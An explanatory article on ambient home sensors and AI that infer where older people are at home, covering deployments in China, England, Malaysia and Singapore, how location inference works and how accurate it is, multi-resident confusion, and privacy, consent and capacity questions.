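# Sensors and AI that track where people are at home: privacy, consent and oversight in the care of older adults and in other households

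## What is ambient sensing in the home, and who uses it?

Ambient sensing means detecting people and their activity with devices fixed in a building, so nobody has to wear, carry or press anything. In homes these are mostly motion detectors, door switches, bed mats and small radars, and sometimes a Wi-Fi router or a water meter. Software can use their signals to estimate which room a person is in, which is called location inference. A location record is the stored sequence of those estimates. Families, care companies and local authorities use the technology mainly to monitor older people who live alone.

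One such person lives in Wuxi, in eastern China, where a radar unit monitors her in bed. *毫米波雷达走进卧室，AI打开养老新世界* (林 and 乐, 2026), a report for the business outlet Yicai, calls her Grandma Li. At 1:10 a.m. on 16 February 2026, the radar unit sent a bed-exit alert to a service desk. An operator responded within three seconds, saw on the screen that nobody was near the device, and rang Li three times without an answer. At 1:15 the operator rang her family, who went to her home. At 1:26 they called back to say that Li had slipped in the living room and had grazes. The operator called an ambulance at 1:29.

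The radar did not detect Li's fall, which happened in another room. The operator could see only that her bed was empty, which would also have been true if she had been making tea with her phone switched off. The accident was confirmed only after three unanswered calls and a visit from relatives.

Reaching the person after an alert can be slow. 紫牛新闻's *毫米波雷达紧急预警 “铁脚板”极速响应救援* (2026) describes a radar alert sent to a community worker's phone in Nanjing in July 2026. Staff found the door locked and heard a Mr Zhao, who had fallen while getting out of bed, answering faintly from inside. They had to call in a locksmith through the police before anyone could take him to hospital.

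### The sensors

The devices differ a good deal in how much they pick up.

- A passive infrared sensor is the cheap motion detector familiar from burglar alarms. It reacts to moving body heat and reports only motion or no motion, so someone reading quietly in an armchair soon drops out of view.
- Door contacts consist of a magnet and a switch. They log each opening of a front door, a bathroom door or a fridge.
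- Bed mats go under the mattress and register whether someone is lying there. A ward in Norway tested mats that also pick up pulse and breathing rate, according to the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Can't understand how they did it before*.
- Radar sends out radio waves, usually a few millimetres long in these products, and measures the reflections. It can follow a person across a room, and software can separate breathing and heartbeat from the tiny movements of the body. A chip-maker's white paper, Texas Instruments' *利用雷达传感器实现更智能的家居、城市和生活* (2023), gives a range of up to 20 metres even for someone sitting completely still.
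- A thermal array takes a coarse grid of temperature readings. The grid is too rough to show a face, but it can show a warm shape on the floor.
- Wi-Fi sensing relies on the way bodies disturb the signals between a router and other devices. No extra hardware may be necessary, and the American cable company Comcast already offers a version called WiFi Motion.
- Bluetooth tags transmit a short signal to receivers around a building. Somebody has to carry the tag, so this is not strictly ambient sensing, but it produces the same sort of location record.
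- Utility meters measure water or electricity use for the whole home. They give no position, only a hint that somebody is there and running taps or boiling a kettle.

### Cameras, pendants and trackers

A camera shows who was in the room and what happened. Ambient sensors record events, such as movement in the hall at 2:14, and somebody has to infer the rest. Suppliers and officials emphasize this difference. The Nanjing report by 紫牛新闻 even claims that radar raises no privacy issue, which is hard to reconcile with its description of a device that monitors breathing, heart rate and sleep around the clock. A home without cameras may still be recorded. Steven Blum watches over his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away with Sensi, an AI device that listens. Rowlands (2026), recommending Blum's essay in *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching*, notes that the device picks up coughs,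 toilet flushes and bits of private conversation.

The wearer of a pendant alarm decides when to call for help by pressing a button, but she cannot do so if she is unconscious or has left the pendant out of reach. Ambient sensors send data whether or not she does anything. A GPS tracker is meant for outdoor use and usually cannot show which room the person carrying it is in.

Care services often combine all of these. Wynn's *Facing the Future* describes a municipal response centre in Tromsø, Norway, that handles bed and chair sensors, motion sensors, some cameras, and safety alarms with and without GPS. On a typical day, one staff member may supervise the alarms of up to 4,000 users.

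### Where the systems run

Some of the largest programmes collect very little data. In Luyang, a district of the Chinese city of Hefei, door sensors and smoke detectors cover more than 600 older people living alone, most of them 80 or over, according to Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026). If a door has not moved for 24 hours, a community worker gets a phone alert, and relatives, community workers and local officials share the follow-up. The district handles around a dozen alerts a day, or roughly one per home every seven weeks.

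Hefei as a whole monitors far more people, over 13,100 by October 2026, according to 央视新闻's *智能门锁、用水检测预警 科技助力守护老人居家安全* (2026), a report from China's state broadcaster. The system raises a lower-level alert after 24 hours without door activity and a higher-level one after 48, and it also checks for unusual electricity use. The city previously relied on a "curtain pact", in which community workers apparently checked whether a resident's curtains had moved, but they could not see the upper floors of tower blocks.

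On 15 June 2026, a door sensor correctly triggered the 48-hour alert for a woman named Dong Xuehua. Staff phoned repeatedly and went to her home, then learned from relatives that doctors were already treating her in hospital for a lung complaint.

Water meters lead to many visits of this kind. In Shanghai's Putuo district, staff phone any monitored resident who uses less than ten litres of water in a day. 央视新闻 found that they received 953 meter alerts in one month, mostly because people were travelling, staying with their children or in hospital.

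Guangzhou, in southern China, has a more elaborate version. Its civil affairs bureau works with the water company and the power utility, and software models each household's normal consumption. The system sends an alert when use stops for a long time or surges. In one case that 林 and 乐 describe, it detected two hours of continuous water use at the home of a 76-year-old resident who was staying with relatives. The family went back and found a dripping tap. The scheme is voluntary and still confined to pilot areas. The bureau presents it as free of privacy pressure, though it acknowledges that some older people worry about the data collection.

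A meter or a front-door switch is unlikely to help much with a stroke. Chen Xu, a sociologist at Wuhan University, told 林 and 乐 that inferring a person's condition from traces of household activity is the least intrusive approach, but that help may come too late in an emergency. Radar can respond faster, and Chinese cities are installing a lot of it. One Nanjing subdistrict had fitted 1,443 homes by July 2026, and the surrounding district planned to equip about 10,000 households with radar and similar devices that year. In Xiamen, nearly 4,500 older people have radar or other smart monitors.

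Malaysia is at an earlier stage. In November 2026 ministers announced a six-month trial of radar and thermal sensors in up to 50 homes at Razak Mansion, a Kuala Lumpur housing complex where more than 60 per cent of residents are older adults. Alerts for a fall or unusual stillness will go to caregivers and security personnel. According to AsiaOne's *Living alone, but not alone* (2026), the project was still being designed, procurement would follow, and the trial was expected to start in early 2027.

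English councils, by contrast, tend to use sensors to decide how much care someone needs. The London borough of Camden planned a pilot from March 2025 with 50 licences for a system called Lilli. Spencer (2025) describes the system in *Full Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)*, the form the council completes before a high-risk use of personal data. Sensors record door openings, movement, temperature, light and power use, usually 10 to 100 times an hour. Over five to seven days the software learns what is normal in that home, such as how often the resident uses the bathroom. After that it flags small departures as "unexpected" and large ones as "at risk". A member of the social care staff gets an alert, looks at the data and talks to the resident.

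*Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* (2025), an evaluation of three English councils by a University of Oxford and RAND Europe programme, identifies three uses for the sensors: assessing care needs, following someone's recovery for a few weeks after an event such as a hospital stay, and long-term monitoring. One council had about 100 active users and another more than 600, while the third was aiming for 60 in a pilot. One council paid a dedicated team to review the data, while another left daily monitoring to relatives and had the supplier handle only urgent alerts.

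### Who wants what

The person the system is meant to monitor generally wants to stay at home and to be found if something goes wrong, but some have limits on what they would accept in return. A friend told Blum, "When I'm old, I'd like the right to fall down." In Kuala Lumpur, a minister acknowledged that residents might hesitate because two government agencies were involved.

Relatives use home sensors for reassurance. The BBC's *AI sensors help hundreds live independently at home* describes Brett Burnell, whose father Keith has dementia and lives in Medway, in south-east England. Brett uses an app to see that the fridge has been opened, and takes it as a sign that his father is eating. Relatives are often the customers too. The Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank that reviewed 50 products for older people, notes in *Tech to Support Older Adults and Caregivers* that in many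 cases a caregiver starts using the product and agrees to its data practices.

Care providers and councils want earlier warning, better use of staff and lower spending. Medway needed millions of pounds in savings and avoided costs from its adult social care budget, according to techUK's *Kyndi and Medway Council case study*, which presents the work of the council's own technology company. The council puts its first-year saving at £1.6 million. That figure warrants some caution, because the Oxford and RAND evaluators tried to do an economic analysis at their three councils and could not get the data.

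Bystanders are everyone else the sensors pick up, including partners, visitors, neighbours and care workers. They usually didn't ask for the sensors, and many would at least like to know about them. Spencer lists the risk that visitors to a Camden home "won't know that their activity is being recorded", but says the system will capture no personal data about them. Yet the software is also supposed to learn when movement rises because a home carer is due, so anyone with the rota could work out which carer was there.

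A care agency may want to know whether its worker arrived and how long she stayed. A landlord may care more about a dripping tap, or about whether anyone is living in the flat. Vendors want to sell their products and collect data to improve their software. Camden's assessment allows fully anonymised data to be stored indefinitely for software improvement, and Guangzhou sends the result of each check back to the utilities to train their models.

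Governments want to prevent deaths that nobody notices. That concern motivated a Hong Kong pilot in which the power company CLP planned to analyse smart-meter patterns to identify more older people in need, as RTHK's *CLP switches to high gear in checks on lone elderlies* (2025) reported. Governments also want information for planning, and Xiamen has built a database covering 537,000 registered older residents, along with care facilities and staff.

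### Personal data, controllers, consent and capacity

Personal data are any information about a living person who can be identified, directly or by combining it with other information, so they include more than names and pictures. When one person lives alone, for example, a count of bathroom visits is mostly information about that person. Camden council attaches its sensor streams to a named resident, although Spencer writes that they are "linked to peoples' environment and ambient conditions, not the person". The same form classes the streams as a possible indicator of health.

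The controller is the person or body that decides why and how to use personal data, and it carries the main legal responsibility. In Camden, the council is the controller. The company behind Lilli is a processor, which means it handles the data on the council's instructions.

Consent is a free, specific and informed agreement that a person can later withdraw. Camden installs sensors only after the resident has signed a consent form, and the sensors are removed if the resident withdraws consent. It is less clear whether consent is also the council's legal ground for using the data. Spencer gives consent as the ground in one part of the assessment, while another part gives "public task", which lets a public body use data to carry out its official functions. Camden Council's notice for residents, *Adult Social Care use of Lilli Assistive Technology*, also gives public task. If public task is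 the ground, the council needs the resident's signature to install the sensors but not to use the data.

In Xiamen, officials put sensors in the living room and by the bed of a 78-year-old man who lives with his wife. CCTV News (央视新闻) reports that his family agreed but does not say whether he did.

Mental capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision, and to communicate a choice. It depends on the decision, so someone may be able to choose what to eat but unable to weigh up a year of monitoring. Camden initially limited its pilot to people it knew had capacity, which leaves out many of the people for whom councils buy these systems. At all three councils in the Oxford and RAND evaluation, typical users included people over 65 with cognitive impairment. The researchers interviewed 16 relatives and other unpaid carers but only three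 users, mainly because users lacked the capacity to consent to an interview.

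## How does a system work out where someone is?

A motion detector in a bathroom sends only the time, a sensor number and the fact that something warm moved. Software has to work out from this which room the movement was in and, in a shared home, who moved. Radar and Wi-Fi sensing produce far more data, but software has to interpret that too. Every location record is therefore a series of guesses, some much better than others.

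*Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* (Kadem, Masri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 48 studies published between 2015 and 2025, selected from 1,339 records. Eighteen used only ambient sensors, 15 used only wearables and 15 used both. Twenty-two concerned people's own homes, 15 concerned institutions and the rest covered both. The review rates wearables as more precise, but ambient sensors as better suited to people with advanced dementia, who may forget a device or take it off. It also recommends fitting the system to the person instead of installing a standard kit.

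### Motion and door sensors

*A Personalised Formal Verification Framework for Monitoring Activities of Daily Living* (Contreras, Smola and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in Edinburgh in which researchers put 15 to 24 motion and contact sensors in each home for one to three weeks. All the participants were older people living alone. When interviewed beforehand, some did not want a motion sensor in the bedroom but were happy to have contact sensors there. However, a contact sensor on a wardrobe can't detect that someone is in the room until they open the wardrobe.

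Each motion sensor covered an angle of 150 degrees and reached up to 7 metres. When it picked up movement, it switched to "detected", then switched to "clear" after 30 seconds without further movement. Because a person sitting still also produces "clear", Contreras and colleagues deleted those signals. They also had to clean up the data from the contact sensors, which sent their status again whenever the temperature changed by one degree, so a drawer could appear to open twice in a row.

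The researchers then drew each home as a graph, with a point for every room and a line for every connection between rooms. Software combined the graph with the sensor events and checked the result against rules written for the resident, based on her routine and general safety guidelines. When the events broke a rule, the software output the sequence of events that led to the violation.

Software that needs a probability for each room often uses a hidden Markov model. The room is "hidden" because nobody observes it directly. "Markov" refers to a simplifying assumption, that the next room depends only on the current one. The designer supplies two sets of probabilities, or estimates them from past data:

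- how likely the person is to stay in each room or move to each of the others between one time step and the next
- how likely each sensor is to fire when the person is in a given room.

The floor plan helps with the first set, because a move from the kitchen to a bedroom at the far end of the corridor gets a probability close to zero.

At each step, the software uses the movement probabilities to predict how likely the person is to be in each room now. It then multiplies each room's probability by the chance of detecting the observed signal if the person were there, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

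This example calculation uses made-up numbers. Before the bathroom sensor fires, the chance that the resident is in the bathroom is 0.1. The probability that the sensor fires is 0.8 if she is there and 0.05 if she is somewhere else, since a heater coming on might trigger it.

- She is in the bathroom and the sensor fires: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08
- She is elsewhere and the sensor fires: 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045

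The bathroom's share of the total is 0.08 / 0.125, or 0.64. One firing has raised the chance that she is there from 10 per cent to 64 per cent, which is still far from certain. If the sensor fires again and she has not moved in between, the same calculation starts from 0.64 and gives 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.018), or about 0.97.

The probability after the second firing is slightly lower if the person could have moved since the first. Suppose a person in the bathroom has a 30 per cent chance of leaving between the two firings, and a person elsewhere has a 10 per cent chance of coming in. The probability that the person is in the bathroom then falls from 0.64 to 0.484 before the second firing, which raises it to about 0.94.

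These figures depend on the generous assumption that the two firings are independent evidence. If a heater set off the sensor the first time, it could easily do so again, and 0.97 would then be much too high.

A sensor's silence is also evidence. If the sensor stays quiet after the first firing, the chance that she is in the bathroom drops from 0.64 to about 0.27. But the sensor would also stay quiet if she were lying still on the bathroom floor, which is when the system is supposed to find her. A better model takes into account the silence of the sensors in every other room and the fact that the front door has not opened.

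Other devices can also help locate someone. *Floor Plan-Agnostic Detection of Gait Speed Drifts Using Ambient Sensors* (2026) lists motion detectors, door contacts and smart plugs as the typical core of systems already in use with older adults. If a smart plug detects that the kettle has been switched on, that is good evidence that someone is in the kitchen.

### Bluetooth signal strength

A Bluetooth system estimates location from the strength of the signal it receives. In open space, doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter, a drop of about 6 decibels. Walls also weaken the signal. If a wall absorbs 6 decibels, a transmitter 3 metres away behind it seems to be 6 metres away. The signal also bounces off walls, metal beds and fridges, and the resulting copies can strengthen or cancel one another, so a small step can change the reading a lot.

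*Deep Attention-based Sequential Ensemble Learning for BLE-Based Indoor Localization in Care Facilities* (Pham, Dang and Le, 2026) uses data from one floor of a working care facility. The floor had 25 fixed beacons, and a caregiver carried a phone that logged their signals during four days of normal work. An observer noted which room she was in. Within one second in the kitchen, the phone recorded signal strengths of both −90 and −97 dBm from the same beacon. In open space, a 7-decibel drop would mean the distance between phone and beacon had more than doubled.

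Many systems use a method called fingerprinting, which does not require calculating distances. Someone first walks around the building recording the signals in each place, and the software later looks for the recording that best matches the signals it is receiving. *Indoor Localization for Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2025) describes a Bluetooth version with an average error of 50 centimetres, though its developers tested it only in a corridor and their own lab room.

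Pham and colleagues counted how often the phone picked up each beacon, which is steadier than signal strength. They looked at runs of 10 to 15 seconds instead of single moments, because a caregiver who was in the corridor a second ago is probably still in it or just outside it. Some runs extended up to 14 seconds past the moment being estimated, which is fine for a record of the day but would delay live tracking.

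Ultra-wideband tags avoid much of the problem by timing very short radio pulses. Someone still has to wear the tag, and the system needs more equipment. Miguel Cruz, Figeys and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy Indoor Positioning and Smart Home Technologies for Assessing and Monitoring Frailty*, installed nine receivers in one small suite.

### Radar

Radar finds distance from the delay of an echo. For someone 3 to 5 metres away the delay is only about 20 to 33 billionths of a second, so home radars usually measure it indirectly. The sensor sends a chirp, a signal whose frequency rises steadily by an amount B over a time T. The echo from a person at distance d returns after 2d/c seconds, where c is the speed of light. By then the outgoing frequency has risen, and the gap between it and the echo's frequency is (B/T) × (2d/c), which increases with the person's distance.

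To separate two people, the sensor needs two distinguishable gaps. A recording of length T can distinguish frequencies about 1/T apart. If the difference in distance is Δd, this gives

(B/T) × (2Δd/c) = 1/T, so Δd = c/2B.

The length of the chirp cancels out, so the range resolution depends only on the bandwidth B. With 4 GHz of bandwidth, the resolution is 300,000,000 / (2 × 4,000,000,000) metres, or 3.75 centimetres.

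Ordinary products have that bandwidth. Rodrigues, Hewston and colleagues (2025), in *The reliability and validity of a non-wearable indoor positioning system*, tested a home sensor named Chirp that operates between 60 and 64 GHz. It has a 120-degree view and produces a sparse cloud of points ten times a second from moving objects up to 8 metres away. Software groups the points into people and follows each group from frame to frame. The device also has a coarse thermal sensor and a microphone, which stayed off during the study. The radar in *Doppler-aided Position-Velocity Tracking of Hidden Objects using mmWave Radar* (2026) has a resolution of about 8.33 centimetres, which corresponds to a bandwidth of 1.8 GHz.

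Resolution, which is easily confused with accuracy, is the smallest separation at which a sensor can tell two objects apart. Its estimate of one person's position may be more or less accurate than that. Distance alone only places a person somewhere on an arc, so the sensor compares the echo at several antennas to find the direction. Resolution is often much coarser in direction than in distance. If a radar can only separate directions 15 degrees apart, two people sitting 5 metres away need to be about 1.3 metres apart to show up as two, so a couple on a sofa could easily appear as one person.

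Walls also limit tracking. *Multi-site Radar Systems for High-Precision Indoor Positioning and Tracking* (2026) notes that engineers often prefer ultra-wideband radar for sensing through walls, while millimetre-wave radar gives finer detail. Some researchers are trying to use millimetre-wave radar to detect targets around corners. The method in *Doppler-aided Position-Velocity Tracking* bounces the signal off a wall, onto the target and back, although the target was a small wheeled robot rather than a person. *mmMirror* (2025) adds a reflecting panel to redirect the beam.

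Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can do a similar job within its line of sight. Kadem and colleagues put the range resolution of indoor versions at 1 to 5 centimetres.

### Wi-Fi

To read the data, a Wi-Fi receiver has to measure how the room has altered each signal. This measurement, called channel state information, gives the signal's strength and phase (the position in the wave's cycle) in many narrow frequency bands within the channel. Copies of the signal arrive by several routes, some direct and some reflected off walls, furniture and people. When someone moves, one of those routes changes length and the copies add up differently, so some frequencies get stronger and others fade.

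Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CSI-Bench*, collected more than 461 hours of such data with commercial routers and household devices. The researchers work for Origin, a company that develops Wi-Fi sensing. For most tasks, the procedure went like this:

1. A household device sent packets to the router 100 times a second, and the router recorded the channel information.
2. The software discarded the phase, which clock errors make unreliable, and kept the strength.
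3. It rescaled the strengths and cut the recording into five-second pieces.
4. A neural network, trained on pieces with known answers, assigned each new piece to a category such as a room.

The network learns what the signal looks like when somebody is in the kitchen of a particular flat, with the router and furniture where they are now. No step in this procedure measures a distance. The same kind of data can also help identify who is moving.

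A more geometric approach tries to reconstruct the person's path. *Cross-Room Passive WiFi Tracking* (2026) does this from another room by estimating the path together with the apparent position of the transmitter. The paper uses a radar track as the standard for comparison, but that track was itself partly an estimate, because outliers had to be removed, sudden jumps repaired and the path smoothed before it could be used.

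### How accurate are they?

The finest measurements tend to come from places where nobody lives.

| Study | Setting | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miguel Cruz and colleagues | Simulated home inside a hospital | Worn ultra-wideband tag | Stated accuracy of up to 10 cm |
| *mmMirror* | Lab, balcony and twin room | Radar with reflecting panel | Median error of 7.9 to 12.8 cm |
| Pham and colleagues | Working care facility | Bluetooth beacons and a carried phone | Macro F1 of 0.44 across 12 to 18 rooms |
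| Zhu and colleagues | Real indoor settings the system had seen in training | Wi-Fi, six possible locations | 87 to 100% correct |
| Zhu and colleagues | Settings new to the system | Wi-Fi, four distance categories | About 30% correct |

The care facility result is a macro F1 score, for which 1 is perfect. An F1 score combines how much of the time spent in a room the system detected with how often it was right when it named that room. "Macro" means that every room counts equally, so a rarely visited bedroom matters as much as the nurses' station. Methods that treated each second separately reached only 0.29, and using sequences raised this to 0.44. Pham and colleagues describe their system as suitable for real-world deployment, which seems optimistic for any purpose that depends on knowing which bedroom someone is in.

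The Wi-Fi system scored 100 per cent in the room test, which involved eight people in six places, but the same places supplied both the training and the test data. The result therefore does not show how well the system would identify rooms in an unfamiliar home. In a different task, estimating which of four distance categories a person was in, accuracy fell from 78–86 per cent under familiar conditions to about 30 per cent with a new home, person or device. Random guessing would score 25 per cent if the categories were equally common. The participants were also aged 23 to 42, so the results may not hold for people in their eighties.

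Radar has good results for walking speed, which is related to position but easier to check. Rodrigues and colleagues asked 35 older adults to walk along a four-metre pressure mat in a clinic. In normal walking, the radar measured an average of 0.954 metres per second and the mat measured 0.974. One co-author worked for the manufacturer. The main sensor lost data from 29 of 653 walks because of a poor connection. A short, straight path in front of the sensor is about the easiest test for radar, and the study did not test whether it could follow the same people around their homes.

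Older research gives similarly mixed results. *In-Home Positioning for Remote Home Health Monitoring in Older Adults* (Chan, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reviews work published up to May 2022. In three studies with patient groups, systems identified the right room 50 to 88 per cent of the time.

Testing accuracy in a real home requires a separate record of where the person was. In the care facility, an observer kept that record. In the Wi-Fi study, participants could tap buttons in a spreadsheet to log which room they were using. Few people would put up with either method for long, which is partly why good evidence from ordinary homes is scarce.

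### More than one person

Most of the methods above work best when there is only one person to find. The Edinburgh participants and everyone in the radar study lived alone. Moon, Abdul Jabbar and colleagues (2026) note in *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Early Cognitive Decline* that most earlier home studies were also restricted to people living alone. Their study in Singapore also accepts people who live with others, and combines motion, door and bed sensors with activity bands and Bluetooth beacons.

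A motion sensor gives the same signal for a resident, her daughter and a care worker. *Multi-Resident Data Association in Smart Homes via MDP Modeling and Behavior Cloning* (Chen, Cumin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice opens a bedroom door, Bob gets up from a chair, and they leave together by the front door. The log records the three events but not who caused them. The software has to assign the first event to Alice, the second to Bob and the third to both.

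Timing can help. If sensors in the kitchen and bathroom fire at the same instant, there are probably two people. But real sensors have delays, which can cause serious errors. In one test recording, a resident came in, put a bag on the couch and walked to the bathroom. The couch sensor did not switch off until several seconds later, and the bathroom sensor came on one second after that. The software assigned the bathroom visit to the other resident, presumably because one person would have had to cross the flat in a second. It then swapped the two people for most of the events that followed.

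Early methods classified each event separately, or used a hidden Markov model that represented only the person who had just triggered a sensor, so they lost track of anyone who was asleep or sitting still. In 2005 Wilson and Atkeson tracked every resident at once, with a separate hidden Markov model for each. Their software kept many possible versions of events, known as particles, and gave more weight to those that fitted the signals. But the number of possible versions grows exponentially as people and events are added.

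Chen and colleagues trained models on recordings in which every event was already labelled with the resident who triggered it. The models use each resident's recent events to assign the next one. One version can also keep several possible histories until later events make one of them more plausible. Across three datasets, their best models assigned about 76 to 82 per cent of events correctly.

Those figures slightly overstate the system's accuracy. On the dataset with the 82 per cent result, a program that assigned every event to a single person would have scored 73 per cent, largely because many of the sessions involved only one resident. The scoring also matched up the identities afresh in each window of 16 events, so confusing two residents early on did not lower the score in later windows. When the researchers lengthened the window to 128 events on the most natural dataset, one model's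 accuracy fell to 46 per cent.

Events caused by two people together were harder still. The models gave the right number of people for only 35 to 42 per cent of them, and usually left somebody out. In two of eight test sessions, one resident spent more than five minutes on a task but the software recorded no time for them, because it had credited the work to the other resident. A relative looking at that record might conclude that one partner had stopped helping with dinner.

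The test homes were also unusually well equipped. All three had at least 16 sensors, and one had a separate pressure mat on each of eight seats in its living and dining areas. People had labelled who caused each event, which would be expensive and intrusive in an ordinary household. The researchers call their work a technical foundation "rather than a deployment-ready solution".

Pets cause a simpler version of the same confusion. Zhu and colleagues trained Wi-Fi models to distinguish people, pets, a cleaning robot and a fan, with 98 to nearly 100 per cent accuracy. *A Survey on Wi-Fi Sensing Generalizability* (2025) reports that the dataset included 20 pets. However, the researchers recorded the animals and machines when nobody was at home. The result shows that the models can tell a moving cat from a moving person, but not that they can recognise an old woman with a cat on her lap.

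A worn tag avoids much of this by attaching an identity to the signal. It works only for people who agreed to wear one and remembered to put it on. When a visitor without a tag walks through the hall, the system detects movement but can't identify the person.

### Language models

Researchers now use language models to interpret sensor logs. *Thou Shalt Not Prompt* (2025) describes a common method in which software turns the sensor data into a written description and asks a language model which activity it represents. Language models already associate stoves with cooking, for example, so this method may need fewer labelled examples from each home. The paper proposes an alternative that compares written descriptions of the sensor data with descriptions of activities, without prompting a large model.

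The results are mixed for working out who moved. Chen and colleagues compared an earlier system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o with their own, which used Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model with downloadable weights. They gave the small model a description of the home, a list of its sensors, and rules such as "a person cannot sit in two chairs at once". They then trained it on labelled events.

| Method | Scripted dataset (MARBLE) | More natural dataset (MuRAL) |
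|---|---|---|
| Assign everything to one person | 73% | 55% |
| Small model without training | 56% | 46% |
| GPT-4o system | 73% | 62% |
| Small trained model without a language model's background knowledge | 79% | 73% |
| Small language model after training | 82% | 77% |

Training on sensor data made far more difference than general knowledge of the world. On the scripted dataset, the GPT-4o system was no more accurate than assigning everything to one person, although it came closer to the number of people present. The trained language model lost most of its advantage over the ordinary neural network when the researchers removed the descriptions of the home and its sensors. Someone would have to write those descriptions for each new household and update them when the furniture moved.

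A model trained in one test home kept some of its accuracy in the other. Trained only on the scripted dataset, it was 70 per cent accurate on the more natural one. When the datasets were swapped, it was 77 per cent accurate, but it assigned most events to a single person.

The comparison included GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but none of the much stronger models released since. Those models may reason better about delayed sensors and impossible journeys, but they would still have to work from the same log, and two different sets of movements sometimes produce identical signals. The small model has the practical advantage that it can run on a computer in the home, such as a Mac mini, so data about the household's movements need not go to an outside company for interpretation.

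## What does a record of someone's movements at home reveal?

A location record that contains only rooms and times can still reveal a lot about how a person lives. In a made-up example, a woman lives alone, and one night her bedroom sensor fires at 22:40, the bathroom sensor at 1:50, 3:20 and 4:45, and the kitchen sensor at 7:30. Anyone reading this record can work out roughly when she went to bed, how often she got up (probably to use the toilet) and when she had breakfast. A reader can conclude little about her health from one night, but if she got up once a night in March and three times a night in May, they may suspect an infection, a new medicine or trouble sleeping.

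A movement record can also reveal overnight visitors and absences. If the front door opens at 19:00, sensors in two rooms keep firing at the same time, and the door then stays shut until 8:00, somebody has probably stayed the night. If nobody moves in the spare room, a reader may conclude that the two people shared a bed, although a visitor asleep on the sofa could produce much the same signals. If the door opens on Friday evening and no sensor detects movement until Sunday, the resident has probably spent two nights away.

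Software can also calculate things from the log that few people would notice by reading it. If two motion sensors four metres apart in a corridor fire five seconds apart, the resident is walking at about 0.8 metres per second. *An Intelligent and Privacy-Preserving Digital Twin Model for Aging-in-Place* (2025) describes earlier systems that estimated walking speed from motion sensors and time away from home from door contacts. According to *Personal Data Protection in Smart Home Activity Monitoring for Digital Health* (2025), the telemedicine project SERENADE combines motion, door and plug sensors with a sleep analyser, a tablet and a smartwatch. Its team wants to track patients' nutrition, personal hygiene, sleep, mobility and cognition, and whether they keep to their treatment.

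### Can software detect early cognitive decline?

SINEW (Sensors In-home for Elder Wellbeing), the Singapore study mentioned in the previous section, is a long-running attempt to infer mild cognitive impairment from this kind of data. People with this condition have a decline in memory or thinking but still manage everyday life, and some later develop dementia.

The project grew out of a two-month pilot with older people living alone, which Rawtaer, Mahendran and colleagues (2020) describe in *Early Detection of Mild Cognitive Impairment With In-Home Sensors*. Of the 49 people who completed it, 28 had mild cognitive impairment and 21 were cognitively healthy.

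| Average per person | Healthy | Impaired | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps a day | 4,033 | 3,407 | 0.40 |
| Minutes away from home a day | 300 | 267 | 0.44 |
| Sleep interruptions a night | 1 | 2 | 0.27 |
| Missed medication a month | 28 | 30 | 0.85 |
| Forgotten keys a month | 21 | 17 | 0.40 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two groups were really the same. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05, and none of the pilot's sensor measurements came close.

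Some of the numbers are also hard to believe. Participants went out about once a day, so the healthy group apparently left their keys behind on about two-thirds of outings. People who live alone would soon notice that. Perhaps participants carried keys without the tag, or the tag lost its connection.

Later papers make the pilot sound more successful than it was. *Beyond single-modality screening*, a 2026 article, says it "distinguished" impaired from healthy people. *Ethical issues when using digital biomarkers and artificial intelligence* lists it among studies that found evidence of differences.

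In the much larger main study, Moon and colleagues plan to follow 200 people aged 65 or over who don't have dementia when they join. They had enrolled 138 by June 2025. A typical one-person home has nine sensors, including motion sensors in three rooms, a contact sensor on the medicine box, and tags on the participant's keys and wallet.

Researchers test each participant's memory and thinking once a year, which gives them a diagnosis to compare with the sensor data.

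*Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Home Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection*, by Subagdja and colleagues, describes software trained to label each week of a person's records "impaired" or "normal". The researchers turned the sensor signals into 15 daily measures, such as moves into the kitchen, outings and missed medication, then averaged them by week. By May 2025 they had 59,214 daily records from 81 people with a clinical result. Their best model labelled about 85 per cent of the weeks correctly, with an F1 score of 0.85. Labelling every week "normal" would have been correct for about 62 per cent.

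That is a real improvement on guessing, but the model may not do as well on new people. The researchers split the records into ten parts, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth. They do not say whether they kept each person's records in the same part. If a woman's March records were used for training and her April records for testing, the model could do well just by learning her particular habits. Moon and colleagues plan to prevent this by putting all of a participant's data in either the training set or the test set.

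Subagdja and colleagues trained one version of their model without data from one participant, whose diagnosis changed during the study. That participant's daily scores fluctuated a lot but broadly followed the yearly diagnoses. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one person.

The weekly records also lacked 76 per cent of the sleep measurements and 83 per cent of the step and heart-rate measurements. Some participants found the bed sensor uncomfortable or forgot to charge the wristband.

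An advantage of this model is that the researchers can extract readable rules from it. One rule classes people as impaired if they rarely move into the living room, bedroom or kitchen. Another classes people with almost the same pattern as normal if they also miss a moderate amount of medication. It is hard to see why missing medication would be a sign of good health, so this rule may describe only a few of the people in the sample.

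In publicity for the project, Singapore Management University's *Introduction* (2025) reported over 90 per cent accuracy, based on 63 people and 13 months of data. The later analysis, which covers more people and a longer period, found lower accuracy. Both results concern a person's condition around the time of the yearly assessment, so they do not show that the sensors can predict who will decline later, which is one of the study's main aims. In April 2026 Moon and colleagues wrote that the full data analysis had not yet begun.

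Some evidence links the timing of everyday activities to cognitive decline. Moon and colleagues cite a study that followed 64 cognitively healthy older adults for about two years. Those who later developed mild cognitive impairment tended to open their pillboxes later in the day and at less regular times.

### Is a system without cameras private?

The Straits Times' *Smart sensors used to detect cognitive decline in seniors who live alone* (2025) contrasts the SINEW sensors with video surveillance and says the sensors monitor people "discreetly". It lists what they track, including sleep, outings and how often people forget their medication. A camera in the living room would show what a resident was wearing, but a record of her sleep could show how often she woke in the night, which the camera would not.

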